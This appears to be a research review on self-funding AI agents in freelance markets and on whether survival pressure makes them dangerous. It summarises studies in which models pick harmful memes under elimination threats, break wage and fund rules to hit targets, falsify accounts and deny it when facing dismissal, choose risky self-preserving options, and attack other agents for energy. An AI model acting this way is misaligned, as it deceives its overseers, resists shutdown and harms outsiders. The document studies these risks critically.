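An agent that finds a market may not keep it for long, because anyone can start a similar agent. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) studies this competition in AI-Work, a simulated freelance market that the three first described in December 2025. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or gives up the chance of income to train in one type of task. Nobody can see an agent's true skill, so clients choose by price and by a public reputation based mostly on recent work.

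The main experiments score each bid as:

U = q^0.6 × x^−0.4

where q is the agent's reputation for that type of task and x is its bid as a fraction of the client's budget. The scoring gives reputation more weight than price, but price still matters a good deal. Halving a bid improves the score as much as a 59% better reputation would. The platform then adds some random variation, to represent clients' individual tastes, and matches agents to jobs.

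Chiu and colleagues ran eight language models against two simple fixed strategies for 100 rounds of 16 jobs each, and averaged the results of ten runs. The open model GPT-OSS-120B came first with 15% of the market. Its winning bids averaged 55% of the client's budget, and it won almost 93% of the time. GPT-5 came close behind with 14.2%, although its winning bids averaged 74% of the budget, so undercutting was not the only way to succeed. The weakest model, Llama 4 Maverick, took 3.7%, less than either fixed strategy.

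Prices fell further when the platform revealed the previous round's winning bids. The agents used this information to undercut one another repeatedly, and they trained less, presumably because lower prices made improving their skills less worthwhile. The agents didn't communicate, and nobody told them to start a price war. When Chiu and colleagues instead tied pay to the quality of the work, the agents trained more and clients got better results.

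Software can also take on many jobs at once, which a human freelancer can't. In a separate simulation of 100 agents that acted at random, the agents with the best reputations took a larger share of the work as each agent was allowed to hold more jobs. Inequality was worst when all the jobs needed the same skill. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for an equal split to 1 when one agent has everything, was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64. A new agent would therefore do better to specialize narrowly than to offer general coding help.

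AI-Work is a simplified model, and Chiu and colleagues don't present it as a forecast. Its main experiments represent skill as a number instead of having agents do actual work, and they count the fees agents receive as earnings without deducting the cost of inference. Including that cost would limit how far prices could fall, since an agent that bids below its costs eventually runs out of money. The limit would be the cost of the cheapest agent able to do the job, but a rival with a sponsor could bid below it for as long as the sponsor was willing to pay. The price cuts by token-info are at least consistent with this, although token-info suffered more from a lack of buyers than from too many rivals.

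If an agent's main asset is access to Fable 5.2, clients can also skip the agent and buy the same access from Anthropic. The agent can charge more than its model calls cost only if it adds something, such as useful data, a tested method, a good reputation or convenience. As models improve, more agents can do the work, but more clients can also get it done without hiring one.

### Revenue is now the limit

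For most of the agents on record, the main obstacle to breaking even is low expected revenue, E[R], not the cost of inference. The eight agents in build or die's April accounts each spent only about 17 cents a day, but their costs would still have had to fall about fiftyfold to match their apparent income. Bitquery's median seller was also limited by low revenue.

The main limit on E[R] probably shifted during 2026 from the ability to do the work to h, the chance of being hired and paid. At a success rate of 2.5%, an agent would have failed at nearly all the freelance work it got, so it hardly mattered that marketplaces turned it away. At 41.3%, the refusals cost it income, because it could do a good deal of the work that it isn't able to apply for. The payment data support this only indirectly, since they cover small automated purchases and not freelance contracts. The direct evidence comes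 from a few agents, such as Aurora and sami, and nobody seems to have repeated their attempts with a model as strong as Fable 5.2.

A better model may improve h somewhat by writing better applications and choosing products that people want, but it can't give an agent a legal identity or a record of satisfied customers. A person can supply the legal identity immediately by opening the accounts, passing the checks and letting the agent do the work, as Masumori did when he set up the storefront for sami's fourth book. Agents that earn more than they cost will probably appear first under this arrangement. The person whose name is on the accounts could still close them, even if the agent paid all its own bills.

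## Why survival pressure might make agents dangerous, and the replies

A person who holds an agent's accounts can stop it by closing them, but only if they notice that something is wrong and the agent has no other way to keep running. Critics of self-funding agents argue that survival rules make trouble more likely and harder to stop. The field records can't show whether the critics are right, because nobody ran the same agent with and without such a rule. Some premises of these arguments are much stronger than others.

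People use "survival pressure" to mean three things. A builder can tell an agent, truthfully or not, that it will stop when its money runs out. A builder can stop the agent at that point, whether or not it knew about the rule. Or builders can copy the agents that lasted, or train new models on what those agents did, so that later agents inherit whatever kept the earlier ones running. Automaton's design includes all three, because an agent reads its balance at every turn, stops at zero and copies itself if it does well. The OpenLife agents faced much less pressure after 9 May, when overspending only paused them until the next morning.

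### Staying on as a means to other goals

The most general argument predates language models. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that capable systems with goals will tend to protect themselves and gather resources unless their designers counteract this. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe these tendencies as incentives, so the argument doesn't require an instinct or a fear of death. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called the idea instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. Applied to an agent, it runs as follows:

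1. The agent chooses actions according to how well they serve its goal.
2. Once it is off, it can do nothing more for that goal, and nobody else will pursue the goal as well.
3. It knows that someone might turn it off, and it can do something to make that less likely.
4. It therefore has a reason to do so, almost whatever the goal is.

An agent translating a novel would have a reason to keep itself running until it finished the last chapter, even if nobody had mentioned survival. A survival rule makes that reason explicit, because the prompt states that the agent might stop and that money would prevent it. The rule also makes the reason permanent, because survival is a task the agent never finishes. Christopher observes that Automaton's design goal is survival, not the completion of tasks. Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) traces the whole dispute to this goal, since the builder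 uses survival as a stand-in for useful work and an agent may find ways to survive that aren't useful.

Sigil Wen, who built Automaton, accepts much of this reasoning. According to TBPN Digest, he argues that computing is finite and costs money, so any agent that sustains itself must earn revenue, and he calls this "agentic sociology". He took the name from the "cosmic sociology" of Liu Cixin's science fiction novels, where similar premises lead civilisations to destroy one another on sight.

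An agent's desire to keep running is harmless if it pays for its compute by selling weather forecasts. It becomes dangerous only if some harmful way to keep running is available and looks better to the agent than the honest ones. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* argues that Automaton's constitution won't prevent this. Terms such as "harm" and "genuine value" take judgement to apply, and a model with enough judgement to apply them can also interpret them to suit itself. It could also use the third law, under which the agent owes strangers no obedience, as an excuse. COAI Research is right that a written rule needs outside enforcement, but it treats the rule's failure as nearly certain, when that depends on how particular models behave.

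The weakest premise is that the agent ranks its actions by their usefulness to a single goal, which a language model may not do. Its developer has also trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and those habits may be strong enough that it accepts being turned off.

A more practical reply is that a sponsor can stop paying. Qu and colleagues call termination "trivial" for an agent whose sponsor supplies its accounts and computing. Such an agent stays on by keeping its sponsor satisfied, which usually means doing what the sponsor wants, or at least appearing to. Nearly every agent on record depends on a sponsor in this way. Cutting off payment does less to stop an agent that has its own money. If sami had controlled its whole $600 and spent $15 a day, it could have run for another 40 days after its sponsor stopped paying, and an agent that broke even could run indefinitely.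 The sponsor would then have to shut down the machine or the accounts.

The instrumental convergence argument requires that the agent know it could be shut down, so researchers can test the argument by warning an agent of shutdown, even falsely. Evidence against it would be a model that had an easy but harmful way to avoid shutdown and took it no more often under a survival rule than when its running costs were guaranteed. The test needs a harmful option because good behavior without one doesn't show that the model would refuse it.

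### Two dollars in hand and three owed

A low balance can also make fraud an agent's only chance to keep running. Suppose an agent has $2 and must pay a $3 bill tonight or shut down for good. It has time for one job. An honest job is sure to pay 80 cents, which leaves the agent 20 cents short. A fraud has a one in ten chance of paying $5 and otherwise pays nothing.

The fraud brings in 50 cents on average, so an agent that only wanted income would take the honest job. But the honest job leaves it no chance of paying the bill, while the fraud gives it one chance in ten, after which it would have $4 left. If being able to carry on is worth V dollars to the agent, over and above tonight's bill, the fraud looks better when:

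0.50 + 0.1 × V > 0.80

That is true for any V above $3. A builder who tells an agent to stay alive above all else has in effect set V very high.

Economists call this pattern gambling for resurrection. The managers of a nearly insolvent bank, for example, make risky loans because the bank will fail if they are cautious. Penalties don't help much either. A $1,000 fine would deter a business with savings, but this agent can lose only its $2, and the victim bears the rest of the loss. The agent also expects to stop tonight whether or not anyone fines it.

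Small changes to the example remove the incentive to gamble. If the bill were $2.70, the honest job would certainly save the agent. If the bill could wait a day, a second honest job would bring the balance to $3.60. Moving the cut-off from zero to, say, $10 doesn't remove the incentive, because an agent about to fall below $10 has the same reason to gamble. It works better to make failure less sudden or less final, as OpenLife's daily pauses did.

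Automaton's tiers do this only in part. Moving to a cheaper model gives the agent more time to earn money honestly, but it also leaves the agent running on a weaker model when it is most tempted to act dishonestly.

The example shows that an agent with a balance near zero has reason to take risks, but those risks need not be dishonest. A bet on a prediction market with the same odds and payout would serve the agent just as well. Fraud becomes attractive when no honest gamble is available in time, or when the fraud has better odds. Automaton's constitution also covers this choice, and under it the agent should take the 80 cents and stop. An agent that reliably put the first law above survival would do so, however large V was.

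The agent has to know about the bill and believe the threat, but nobody has to carry out the threat. The argument can also be tested with unusual precision. A researcher could repeatedly offer a model the same two jobs, one honest and one fraudulent, while varying its debt between $2.70 and $3. If the model chose fraud equally often with either debt, the prospect of running out of money wouldn't be the cause, however often it cheated.

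### Selection without intent

The survival rule could make a population of agents worse even if the agents have no information about the rule. Suppose 1,000 agents start work and 100 of them cut corners, perhaps by skipping checks or exaggerating what they sell. Each week 90% of the corner-cutters survive, compared with 80% of the others. After 20 weeks about 12 corner-cutters and 10 others remain, so the corner-cutters' share rises from 10% to 54%, although no agent has changed its behaviour.

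Shutdown alone only removes agents, so it leaves fewer corner-cutters than there were at the start. Their number grows only if agents are copied. If each survivor can pay for offspring that inherit its instructions, the habits that kept it running spread, whether or not anyone intended that. Conway Research relies on "selection pressure" to determine which lineages of automatons survive.

Simulations confirm that selection can act quickly on language-model agents. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), each new agent inherited an altered copy of an existing agent's prompt. In a market condition based on text-token use, one founder's descendants made up 93% of the final agents on average. In a neutral condition, the leading founder's share was 32%, so one lineage can become common largely by luck. If most surviving agents share a habit, a builder therefore can't conclude that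 the habit helped them survive.

Selection favours whatever keeps agents running, which in a market may be good work rather than dishonesty. The usual reply, as COAI Research describes it, is that customers leave agents that treat them badly, so those agents run out of money first. The simulated economy in *Economy of Minds* (2026) worked roughly this way. Agents whose output helped later agents finish a task gained wealth, survived longer and produced more variants.

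The mathematical model by Lo and Zhao gives a condition for when such rewards are enough. An agent can help people, at a cost of c, or spend everything on its own growth. Both c and the reward B that people can give are fractions of what an agent normally has available for growth. People reward a helpful agent with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how well they tell the two apart. Selection favours fully helpful agents when:

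(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

If helping reduces an agent's growth by 20% and the reward for helping raises it by 50%, people must tell helpful agents from selfish ones correctly at least 70% of the time for the helpful ones to keep up. At 60%, rewards give helpful agents only a 10% advantage, which is less than the 20% they lose by helping. If people reward agents at random, selfish agents collect as much as helpful ones, so selection never favours helping, however large the rewards.

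Customers who pay a cent a call probably won't meet that standard unless checking is nearly free, since few would spend five cents of inference to verify a one-cent answer. An agent with a bad reputation can also open a new wallet. Lo and Zhao add that checking is partly a public good. If everyone benefits from better-behaved agents but only some people pay to tell good agents from bad ones, those people do worse than their neighbours and the checking may die out. When people judge imperfectly, harsher penalties can favour agents that are good at looking honest or at evading control.

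COAI Research itself answers that the market stops protecting people once agents trade mainly with one another, which is only partly right. A program that buys token prices needs accurate ones, and it can drop a bad supplier as readily as a person can. But neither programs nor people have much reason to leave a supplier that serves them well and harms somebody else. An agent that posts spam to advertise an excellent price feed, for example, may keep all its buyers.

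Selection happens only if some agents actually shut down sooner than others, and it does lasting damage only if there is copying or retraining. Telling a model that it might be shut down therefore doesn't test the selection argument. The argument would be much weaker if agents that deceived customers or harmed outsiders regularly went out of business sooner than honest ones. The graveyard at build or die can't show whether they do, because it recorded how long agents lasted but didn't systematically record how honestly they behaved.

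### Buterin's feedback distance and Wen's case for openness

Vitalik Buterin's objection to Automaton is about human feedback more than an agent's motives. In a post on X on 19 February 2026, part of which appears in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, he told Wen that "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs" is bad for the world. Nancy explains this feedback as people watching what an AI does and then correcting it or stepping in.

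A sponsor who gets a bill every month has a regular reason to ask whether an agent is doing anything worthwhile. If the agent pays its own bills, it can keep running without anyone asking. An agent that acts every half hour takes 48 steps between daily checks and about 1,440 between monthly ones, and a mistake in the first step can affect all the rest.

Buterin thought the immediate harm was "slop", which doesn't solve people's problems and isn't even good entertainment. He thought the later harm was much more serious. Once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, he wrote, this approach maximises the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome". He already held a version of this view in November 2023, when, according to FXStreet (2023), he favoured direct links between brains and computers, partly because people who took part in each decision would have less reason to leave high-level planning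 to the machine. CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* reports that in January 2025 he contrasted independent, self-replicating AI with AI that works like "mecha suits for the human mind".

Early on, sami published a flood of bad articles, which gives the charge of slop some support. The articles improved after a person stepped in, which is the kind of correction Buterin has in mind. But sami had a sponsor and was closely supervised at the time, so distance from people can't have been the main reason the articles were bad. Wu Shuo Blockchain offers a better explanation, which is that agents that need money turn first to work that is cheap to produce and hard to check.

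Buterin also complained that automatons are not sovereign, because they run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that calling them sovereign encourages people to ignore their dependence on a few companies. This complaint is in tension with his main point, because the dependence lets those companies cut an agent off, and an agent without it would be even further from human correction.

In an interview dated the same day and summarised by TBPN Digest, Wen acknowledged that agents might spend money because of hallucinations, use up their users' funds or exploit online platforms' payment schemes on a large scale. He argued that it was safer to build such agents in public, where others could watch them develop, than to let the same technology emerge in private.

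Publishing the code helps because outsiders can find faults in it and researchers can run the program under controlled conditions, as Christopher wanted. But the code doesn't show what a particular automaton has done, and Wen himself expected the profitable ones to keep their methods secret. Publishing it also lets anyone run a copy with the constitution removed. Publishing the agents' activity logs as well would answer Buterin better.

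Others defended the experiment without disputing its risks. Nancy quotes Nader Dabit, formerly of the blockchain company Eigen Labs, who thought cryptocurrency needed more experiments of this kind and that the bad ones could die naturally. Wei Dai, a research partner at the investment firm 1kx, thought it futile to tell people what not to build and preferred to shape the platforms on which the agents run. Buterin might accept much of that, since he also expected rapid progress whatever anyone did and wanted people to choose its direction. The remaining disagreement is whether releasing a self-copying agent is a good direction to choose. Dabit also assumes that failed experiments end by themselves, which is least certain for a program designed to keep itself running.

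Feedback distance doesn't depend on any form of survival pressure. An agent living on a large donation, with no survival rule, could be just as far from human correction as an automaton. A finding that models stay honest under threat of shutdown would therefore do little to weaken Buterin's objection. The objection would be weaker if people caught and fixed the mistakes of unattended agents about as fast as those of supervised ones, perhaps because customers complained promptly.

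### Gradual loss of human influence

People could lose out even if every agent behaved honestly. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people. In COAI Research's summary, states rely on taxes from human labour, companies need workers, and markets respond to human customers. If AI does the work and pays the taxes, institutions have less reason to consider what people want. The effects also reinforce one another, because those who gain economic power can use it to influence politics and culture, and so gain more power.

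COAI Research regards Automaton as a direct implementation of this process, since an automaton can be worker, manager, investor and customer at once. But most of the argument applies to any AI that replaces human labour. A translator replaced by an agent loses the work whether a company owns the agent or the agent owns itself. Self-funding does change who gets the money. A company's profits go to people, though perhaps very few, while an agent with its own wallet could keep its surplus and spend it on more computing.

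Masumori and colleagues see dependence as a reason for some optimism. An OpenLife agent needs budgets, platforms, human oversight and the recognition of its peers to continue. They argue that if alignment means that the conditions an agent needs to persist are compatible with those that others need, an agent's effort to keep itself going may help to stabilise that alignment. Instrumental convergence also supports this optimism, because an agent that can't run without people has a reason to keep them willing and able to help.

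Lo and Zhao's model suggests how fragile this could be. Besides ordinary rewards, it includes shocks, such as a hardware failure or a coordinated shutdown, that hit every agent in a lineage at once. People then help to restore the agents that were useful to them, so useful behaviour works like insurance. If people judge perfectly and give no other reward, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is:

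f = p/c − (1 − p) × (h_A / h_H)

Here p is the chance of a shock in each generation of agents, c is again the cost of helping, h_A is the lineage's ability to restore itself, and h_H is people's ability to restore it. The result can't go below 0 or above 1.

With a 2% chance of a shock and a 5% cost of helping, a lineage that depends fully on people to restore it would devote 40% of its activity to helping them. If it could restore itself a fifth as well as people could, that share would fall to about 20%. At about two-fifths as well, it would stop helping altogether, long before it became independent. Even a fully dependent lineage would stop helping if people correctly told helpful agents from selfish ones less than about 78% of the time. Growth in the number of agents can also weaken the incentive to help, even without new technology, because the same amount of human help has to cover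 more of them.

The model also partly supports Masumori and colleagues. When agents can't restore themselves at all, a shrinking human population leaves them more exposed to shocks, so their numbers fall and they do less damage. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, this prevents the agents from driving the human population to zero, even if they help too little for that population to grow. But the model assumes that selfish agents harm people, and its numbers describe a simplified population, not OpenLife or Automaton. It shows that agents' dependence on people is not enough by itself, because people also have to direct their help to the agents that behave well, and the agents have to keep needing that help.

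A sponsor's power to stop paying is less useful here than against a single misbehaving agent, because each company may have good reason to keep a profitable agent running even if people as a whole would be better off with fewer such agents. This process can happen without any threat of shutdown, though selection could speed it up by favouring agents that reinvest everything they earn. The worry would look misplaced if agents came to do a large share of paid work while people still owned them, received most of the surplus and remained the customers whose preferences counted. Agents still spend far too little over x402 to show which outcome to expect.

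## Experiments that put agents under survival pressure

A clean test of the arguments about survival pressure would give the same model the same choices, some of them harmful, with and without a survival rule. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 come near this, but most varied something other than the survival rule, such as the supply of food or a profit target, or varied several things at once. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) came closest, using a simulated market in which models choose internet memes to post.

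### Ten models in a market for memes

In each round, a model read a news article and a Reddit discussion about a real event that had gone viral, such as Will Smith slapping Chris Rock. It then picked a meme and a Reddit community to post it in. A formula awarded karma, Reddit's measure of popularity, based on the meme's appeal and how well it suited the community. Some memes were harmful, meaning they used slurs, mocked people for traits such as disability or religion, presented false claims as fact, or advocated harm. The models were told that offensive memes had a 30% chance of being removed, which carried a penalty. They weren't told which memes counted as harmful or how much karma each would earn.

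In the low-pressure version, a model had to raise its balance from 15,000 karma to 25,000. In the high-pressure version, the target was 50,000, and Sakib and colleagues also told the model that it was losing because of cautious play and that it faced elimination. In the sample prompt, elimination comes at a balance of 10,000 karma, but elsewhere they describe it as the penalty for missing the target.

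All ten models chose harmful memes more often under high pressure, by 14.83 percentage points on average (95% interval 10.40 to 19.26). The increase ranged from 6.90 points for Mistral Small to 26.33 for Qwen3-235B, and GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39% to 61%. If pressure made no difference, the chance of all ten moving in the same direction would be about 1 in 500.

The size of the effect on any one model is much less certain. The interval for GPT-5.1's increase runs from 8 to 35 percentage points, and it may be too narrow. GPT-5.1's two percentages are exactly 9 and 14 out of 23, so they may come from far fewer choices than the 98 events Sakib and colleagues report as their sample.

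The models also filled in a form before each choice, describing the situation, their priorities and their reasons. Declaring a priority might have pushed them towards harm, so Sakib and colleagues repeated the test on two models without the form. The increase was 15.6 points for GPT-5.1, somewhat smaller than with the form, and 18.8 points for Gemini 3 Flash, almost the same as with it.

The shift apparently came at the start and didn't grow. Sakib and colleagues looked for a trend over the rounds of each run and found almost none that was statistically significant. This is weak evidence about any single model. GPT-5.1's estimated trend under pressure, for example, would add nearly 30 points over 25 rounds, but the data are too noisy to distinguish it from zero. The ten models together give stronger evidence, because under pressure five trends were upward, five were downward, and the average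 was almost exactly zero. The models also declared karma their priority from the first round. They seem to have reacted to the prompt rather than to their losses in the game.

Even without any threat, the models chose harmful memes often, from 26% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash to 79% for Gemma 3 12B. Sakib and colleagues sorted 380 of the choices counted as harmful by hand, and judged 152 of the memes genuinely harmful and 228 merely edgy. They don't report which kind accounted for the increase, so the rise in serious harm could be much smaller than 15 points.

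### The elimination rule and the threatening language

The high-pressure prompt differed from the low-pressure one in its target, rule, account of past losses and tone. Sakib and colleagues ran a further test on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B to separate the effects of some of these differences. Each model faced the same 33 events under every version of the prompt, for a total of 1,089 decisions.

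| Change to the prompt | Change in harmful choices (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to maximise karma, with no target or threat | −2.0 | −12.2 to 8.2 |
| Threatening language only | −3.0 | −10.1 to 3.0 |
| Target raised from 25,000 to 50,000, no elimination | −1.0 | −10.2 to 8.2 |
| Elimination rule added in calm language, target 50,000 | +9.2 | 1.0 to 17.3 |
| Aggressive wording added to the elimination rule | +2.0 | −7.1 to 11.1 |
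| Full pressure compared with the mildest version | +10.1 | 2.0 to 19.2 |

Sakib and colleagues conclude that the elimination rule drives the effect. Adding it in calm language raised harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%, and no other change made a clear difference on its own. The instruction to maximise karma is the most useful comparison because it closely resembles what an ordinary business might tell an agent. Harmful choices fell slightly with this instruction, even though the model was told to pursue karma aggressively as "the only measure of success".

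This is the best available evidence that a survival rule does something that a profit goal doesn't, but it isn't strong. The interval for the rule barely excludes zero, while the interval for the profit instruction includes increases of up to 8 points. The two changes differ by 11.2 points, with a rough 95% interval of about −2 to 24 if they are treated as independent, so the rule may have had no more effect than the instruction. The instruction's effect also varied across the three models. GPT-5.1's harmful choices fell from 27% to 15%, while Qwen3-32B's rose from 52% to 59%.

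An earlier test on the same three models gave rather different numbers. Raising the target alone added 9.3 points, and adding the elimination rule brought the increase to 29.3. When Sakib and colleagues then added the story of past losses, the increase fell to 14.4. A losing streak seems unlikely to make a threatened agent behave better, so much of this variation is probably noise. Both tests found that the rule increased harm, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

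The rule's effect may also not come from a wish to survive. In another variation, the models read the same high-pressure prompt but advised a client instead of playing for themselves. If they had chosen harmful memes to save themselves, they should have chosen fewer for the client. They chose them more often, by an average of 9.1 percentage points, though most of the increase came from Gemini 3 Flash, which went from 27% to 48%. A simpler explanation is that models treat a target as very important when missing it means elimination, whoever would be eliminated. This suggests that an agent working for a desperate client could behave as badly as one working for itself.

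### A bad way to survive

Harmful memes had the highest base score in 70% of cases, which makes the market look as though it rewarded harm. It did not, once the risk of removal is included. A meme with a base score of b earned 6b karma in the right community. A harmful one had a 30% chance of earning nothing and costing 4b, so on average it brought in:

0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b

The best harmful meme was worth less karma than the best funny one in all 98 events, averaging 2,854 compared with 5,425.

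Posting harmful memes was also a poor choice for an agent that cared only about avoiding elimination. In the sample high-pressure prompt, the agent has 13,240 karma and needs 1,365 a round to reach its target. An average funny meme in the right community would earn about 4,500. An average harmful one, if moderators removed it, would lose the agent about 3,400 and put it below 10,000, where it faced elimination. These agents had a safer option that also earned more karma, whereas an agent that has $2 and owes $3 may have no way to survive except fraud.

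The models couldn't calculate this because they didn't know the scores. They apparently assumed that offensive memes pay well, and they were told in the prompt that cautious play had caused their losses, which encouraged them to take risks. When Sakib and colleagues raised the stated probability of removal to 50%, harmful choices rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance.

In a tournament between the ten models, the three that chose harmful memes least often, between 22% and 23% of the time, took the top three places. The two Gemma models, which chose them 88% and 92% of the time, came last. The same payoffs explain much of this result, because harmful memes earned about half as much as funny ones. Nine of the ten models would have finished with more karma if they had earned their own average for a funny meme whenever they chose a harmful one. A market with such payoffs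 will usually reward agents that avoid harm, but the ranking could be different where moderators seldom remove anything or where the victims aren't customers.

Sakib and colleagues also report that punishment didn't deter the agents, which chose harmful memes 63.3% of the time after a removal and 34.5% after a round without one. This comparison is misleading because agents that post more harmful memes have more posts removed, so they are overrepresented in the rounds after a removal. Those agents might have posted even more harmful memes without the penalty. A fairer test would compare each model's choices after moderators happened to remove its harmful posts with the same model's choices after they happened to leave its harmful posts up.

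### Naming the harm less often

Under high pressure, nine of the ten models were less likely to mention a risk when they chose a harmful meme. GPT-5.1 mentioned one every time under low pressure but only 43% of the time under high pressure. The exception was Gemma 3 27B, which rose from 29% to 39%. The models' descriptions were about as long under high pressure as under low pressure, so shorter descriptions don't explain the drop.

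Sakib and colleagues measured this by searching each description for about thirty terms such as "offensive", "risky" and "ban". Some of these terms concern danger to the agent's score more than harm to others. The search also matched terms inside longer words, so "ban" would match "urban". The results agreed only moderately with the judgement of three language models that read a sample of the descriptions. A model could also have recognised the harm without mentioning it.

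When asked directly, models called 81 of 92 memes harmful, but they mentioned harm for only 49 of the same memes when choosing under pressure. The figures aren't quite comparable, since answering a question about harm is different from raising it unprompted, but the models could evidently recognise most of the harm. They named it 12.6 points more often when advising a client than when playing for themselves, though they also recommended more of it. A person who reads an agent's explanations to catch misconduct may miss more of it when the agent is playing for itself.

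Sakib and colleagues trained a small model to check each decision before posting. It correctly passed or blocked 97.5% of test decisions, compared with 74% for GPT-5.1. But its input included the meme's category, which nearly determines the answer. It scored about 75% on an outside collection of memes, compared with 56% for GPT-5.1, and this result is a better indication of how useful it might be.

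### Profit targets with no threat

Agents can break rules to meet a target even when nobody threatens to remove them. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) introduced EconSafeBench, a set of 828 business decisions in which a model uses tools to set wages, place trades or publish prices. In each case the model can break a rule, such as a minimum wage or a limit on one asset's share of a fund. The pressure to break it comes from a user's request, from another person in the scenario, or only from the model's own performance goal.

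Eight models broke the rules in 8.5% (GLM-5) to 40.6% (Qwen2.5-7B) of the cases in which they acted. When they had only a performance goal, the range was 10.1% to 29.5%. In one test, none of the models exceeded a fund's limit on a single asset when a user openly asked them to, but with only a target for returns, GPT-5.4-mini exceeded it 92% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 94%. An open request may make the violation easier to recognise. But the models broke the minimum wage rule more often when asked (44% to 100% of the time) than on their own (at most 25%).

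Ling and colleagues also ran some scenarios for 30 periods, with the agent remembering what it had done. They raised the target every ten periods in one set of runs and kept it fixed in another. In the fund-management scenario, every model stayed within the limit for the first ten periods. The target then exceeded what a lawful portfolio could earn, and the average violation rate rose to 87.5%. No model broke the limit when the target was fixed.

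The wage scenario gave a more mixed result. In the last ten periods, the company wanted to pay 2,200 yuan a month, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five of the eight models set illegal wages in 47% to 100% of their decisions, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 never did. In a third scenario, about prices on a delivery platform, the rising target made no difference to seven of the eight models.

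An impossible target therefore had a much larger effect than the elimination rule in *MemeEconomy*, where a higher target alone seemed to do little. This is probably because the meme agents could earn plenty of karma without doing harm, whereas Ling and colleagues' agents could meet their final targets only by breaking the law. Similarly, most self-funding agents on record have no honest way to cover their costs, so expecting them to break even could be risky even if no one threatens to switch them off.

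Andon Labs' Vending-Bench also gives a model a commercial goal over a long period. Ling and colleagues point out that such tests measure whether an agent stays coherent, not whether it follows rules, and that none includes a matched run without sustained pressure.

### An accountant facing dismissal

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models act as a company's financial manager, reading its accounts and reporting the results to the board. They told each model in the prompt that consecutive losses would lead to its dismissal and that it might not be fully monitored. The company made a profit in 2020 and 2021 and a loss in each of the next three years.

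Each model went through the five years five times, so there were 20 reports for each year. All 40 reports for the profitable years were accurate. The models gave false profits in 7 of the 20 reports for the first year of losses, 10 for the second and 14 for the third. They also overwrote the company's original data 23 times. When Lu and colleagues confronted them with the evidence, every model except GLM-4.5 denied changing anything.

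This is serious misconduct, but the main experiment doesn't show that the threat caused it. A model has no reason to invent a profit for a company that already has one, so the accurate reports from good years are a weak comparison. Some models might also falsify bad results to please the board, even without a threat of dismissal. The rise from 7 to 14 could mean that the threat had a growing effect, but it could also mean that a model that had lied once kept lying to keep its story consistent. Repeating the loss years without the threat would help separate these explanations.

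Lu and colleagues also tested 20 models on 1,000 written scenarios, each offering a safe choice that might lead to the model's shutdown and a risky one that would preserve it. They asked each model for a "superficial thought", which users would see, and an "inner thought", which would stay hidden. GPT-5-Chat made the risky choice in 0.9% of its superficial thoughts and 92.7% of its inner thoughts.

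The second figure probably reflects how the question was asked more than what the model would do. Asking a model for both a public thought and a secret one comes close to asking it to write a character with something to hide. Llama 3.1 8B made the risky choice in 46% of its inner thoughts, but in only 4% of cases when Lu and colleagues asked for a single answer. They acknowledge that there is no agreed way to reveal a model's real thoughts.

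Their tests with single answers are more informative about why a model might resist shutdown. They added a paragraph to the prompt saying that fulfilling the model's mission was the most important thing and that the model could no longer help anyone once it was shut down. With this addition, Qwen3-8B's rate of risky choices rose from 8.2% to 46.4%, and the rates for two other small models roughly doubled. Because the paragraph gave the models the instrumental convergence argument, the results don't show that they would have reasoned this way on their own.

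### Scarcity, attacks and donations

Other researchers put agents in worlds where they must find energy to survive. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, used a version of Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures gathering food on a grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and gained 50 from a food source. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could share energy with their neighbours, or kill them and take theirs. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

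In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. These percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, so each model probably had only six trials, with GPT-4o attacking in five.

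Adding one sentence that told the agent it was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's original aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since it faded when the danger was only a game. But GPT-4o may instead have been continuing the kind of story the prompt suggested, in which case its behavior would also change with the wording. The two-agent test had no version with plentiful food, so it doesn't show how much of the violence scarcity caused.

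In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure from the north. When the path was safe, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always obeyed. When the path crossed poison that would soon kill them, each obeyed in only a third of trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the poison every time. The safe path makes this test better controlled than the one with two agents, but refusing to cross the poison harms nobody. Refusing could also be a sensible reading of the instruction, since the agent might die before bringing back the treasure.

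In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), agents had to earn the energy they used for inference to keep running, much as a self-funding agent has to earn money for its compute. Five small models earned energy by answering exam questions and spent it on every text token they produced, with larger models spending more per token. A model that ran out stopped until another agent gave it energy. The prompt described staying active as the agents' main motivation and told them to maximise either their own energy or the group's.

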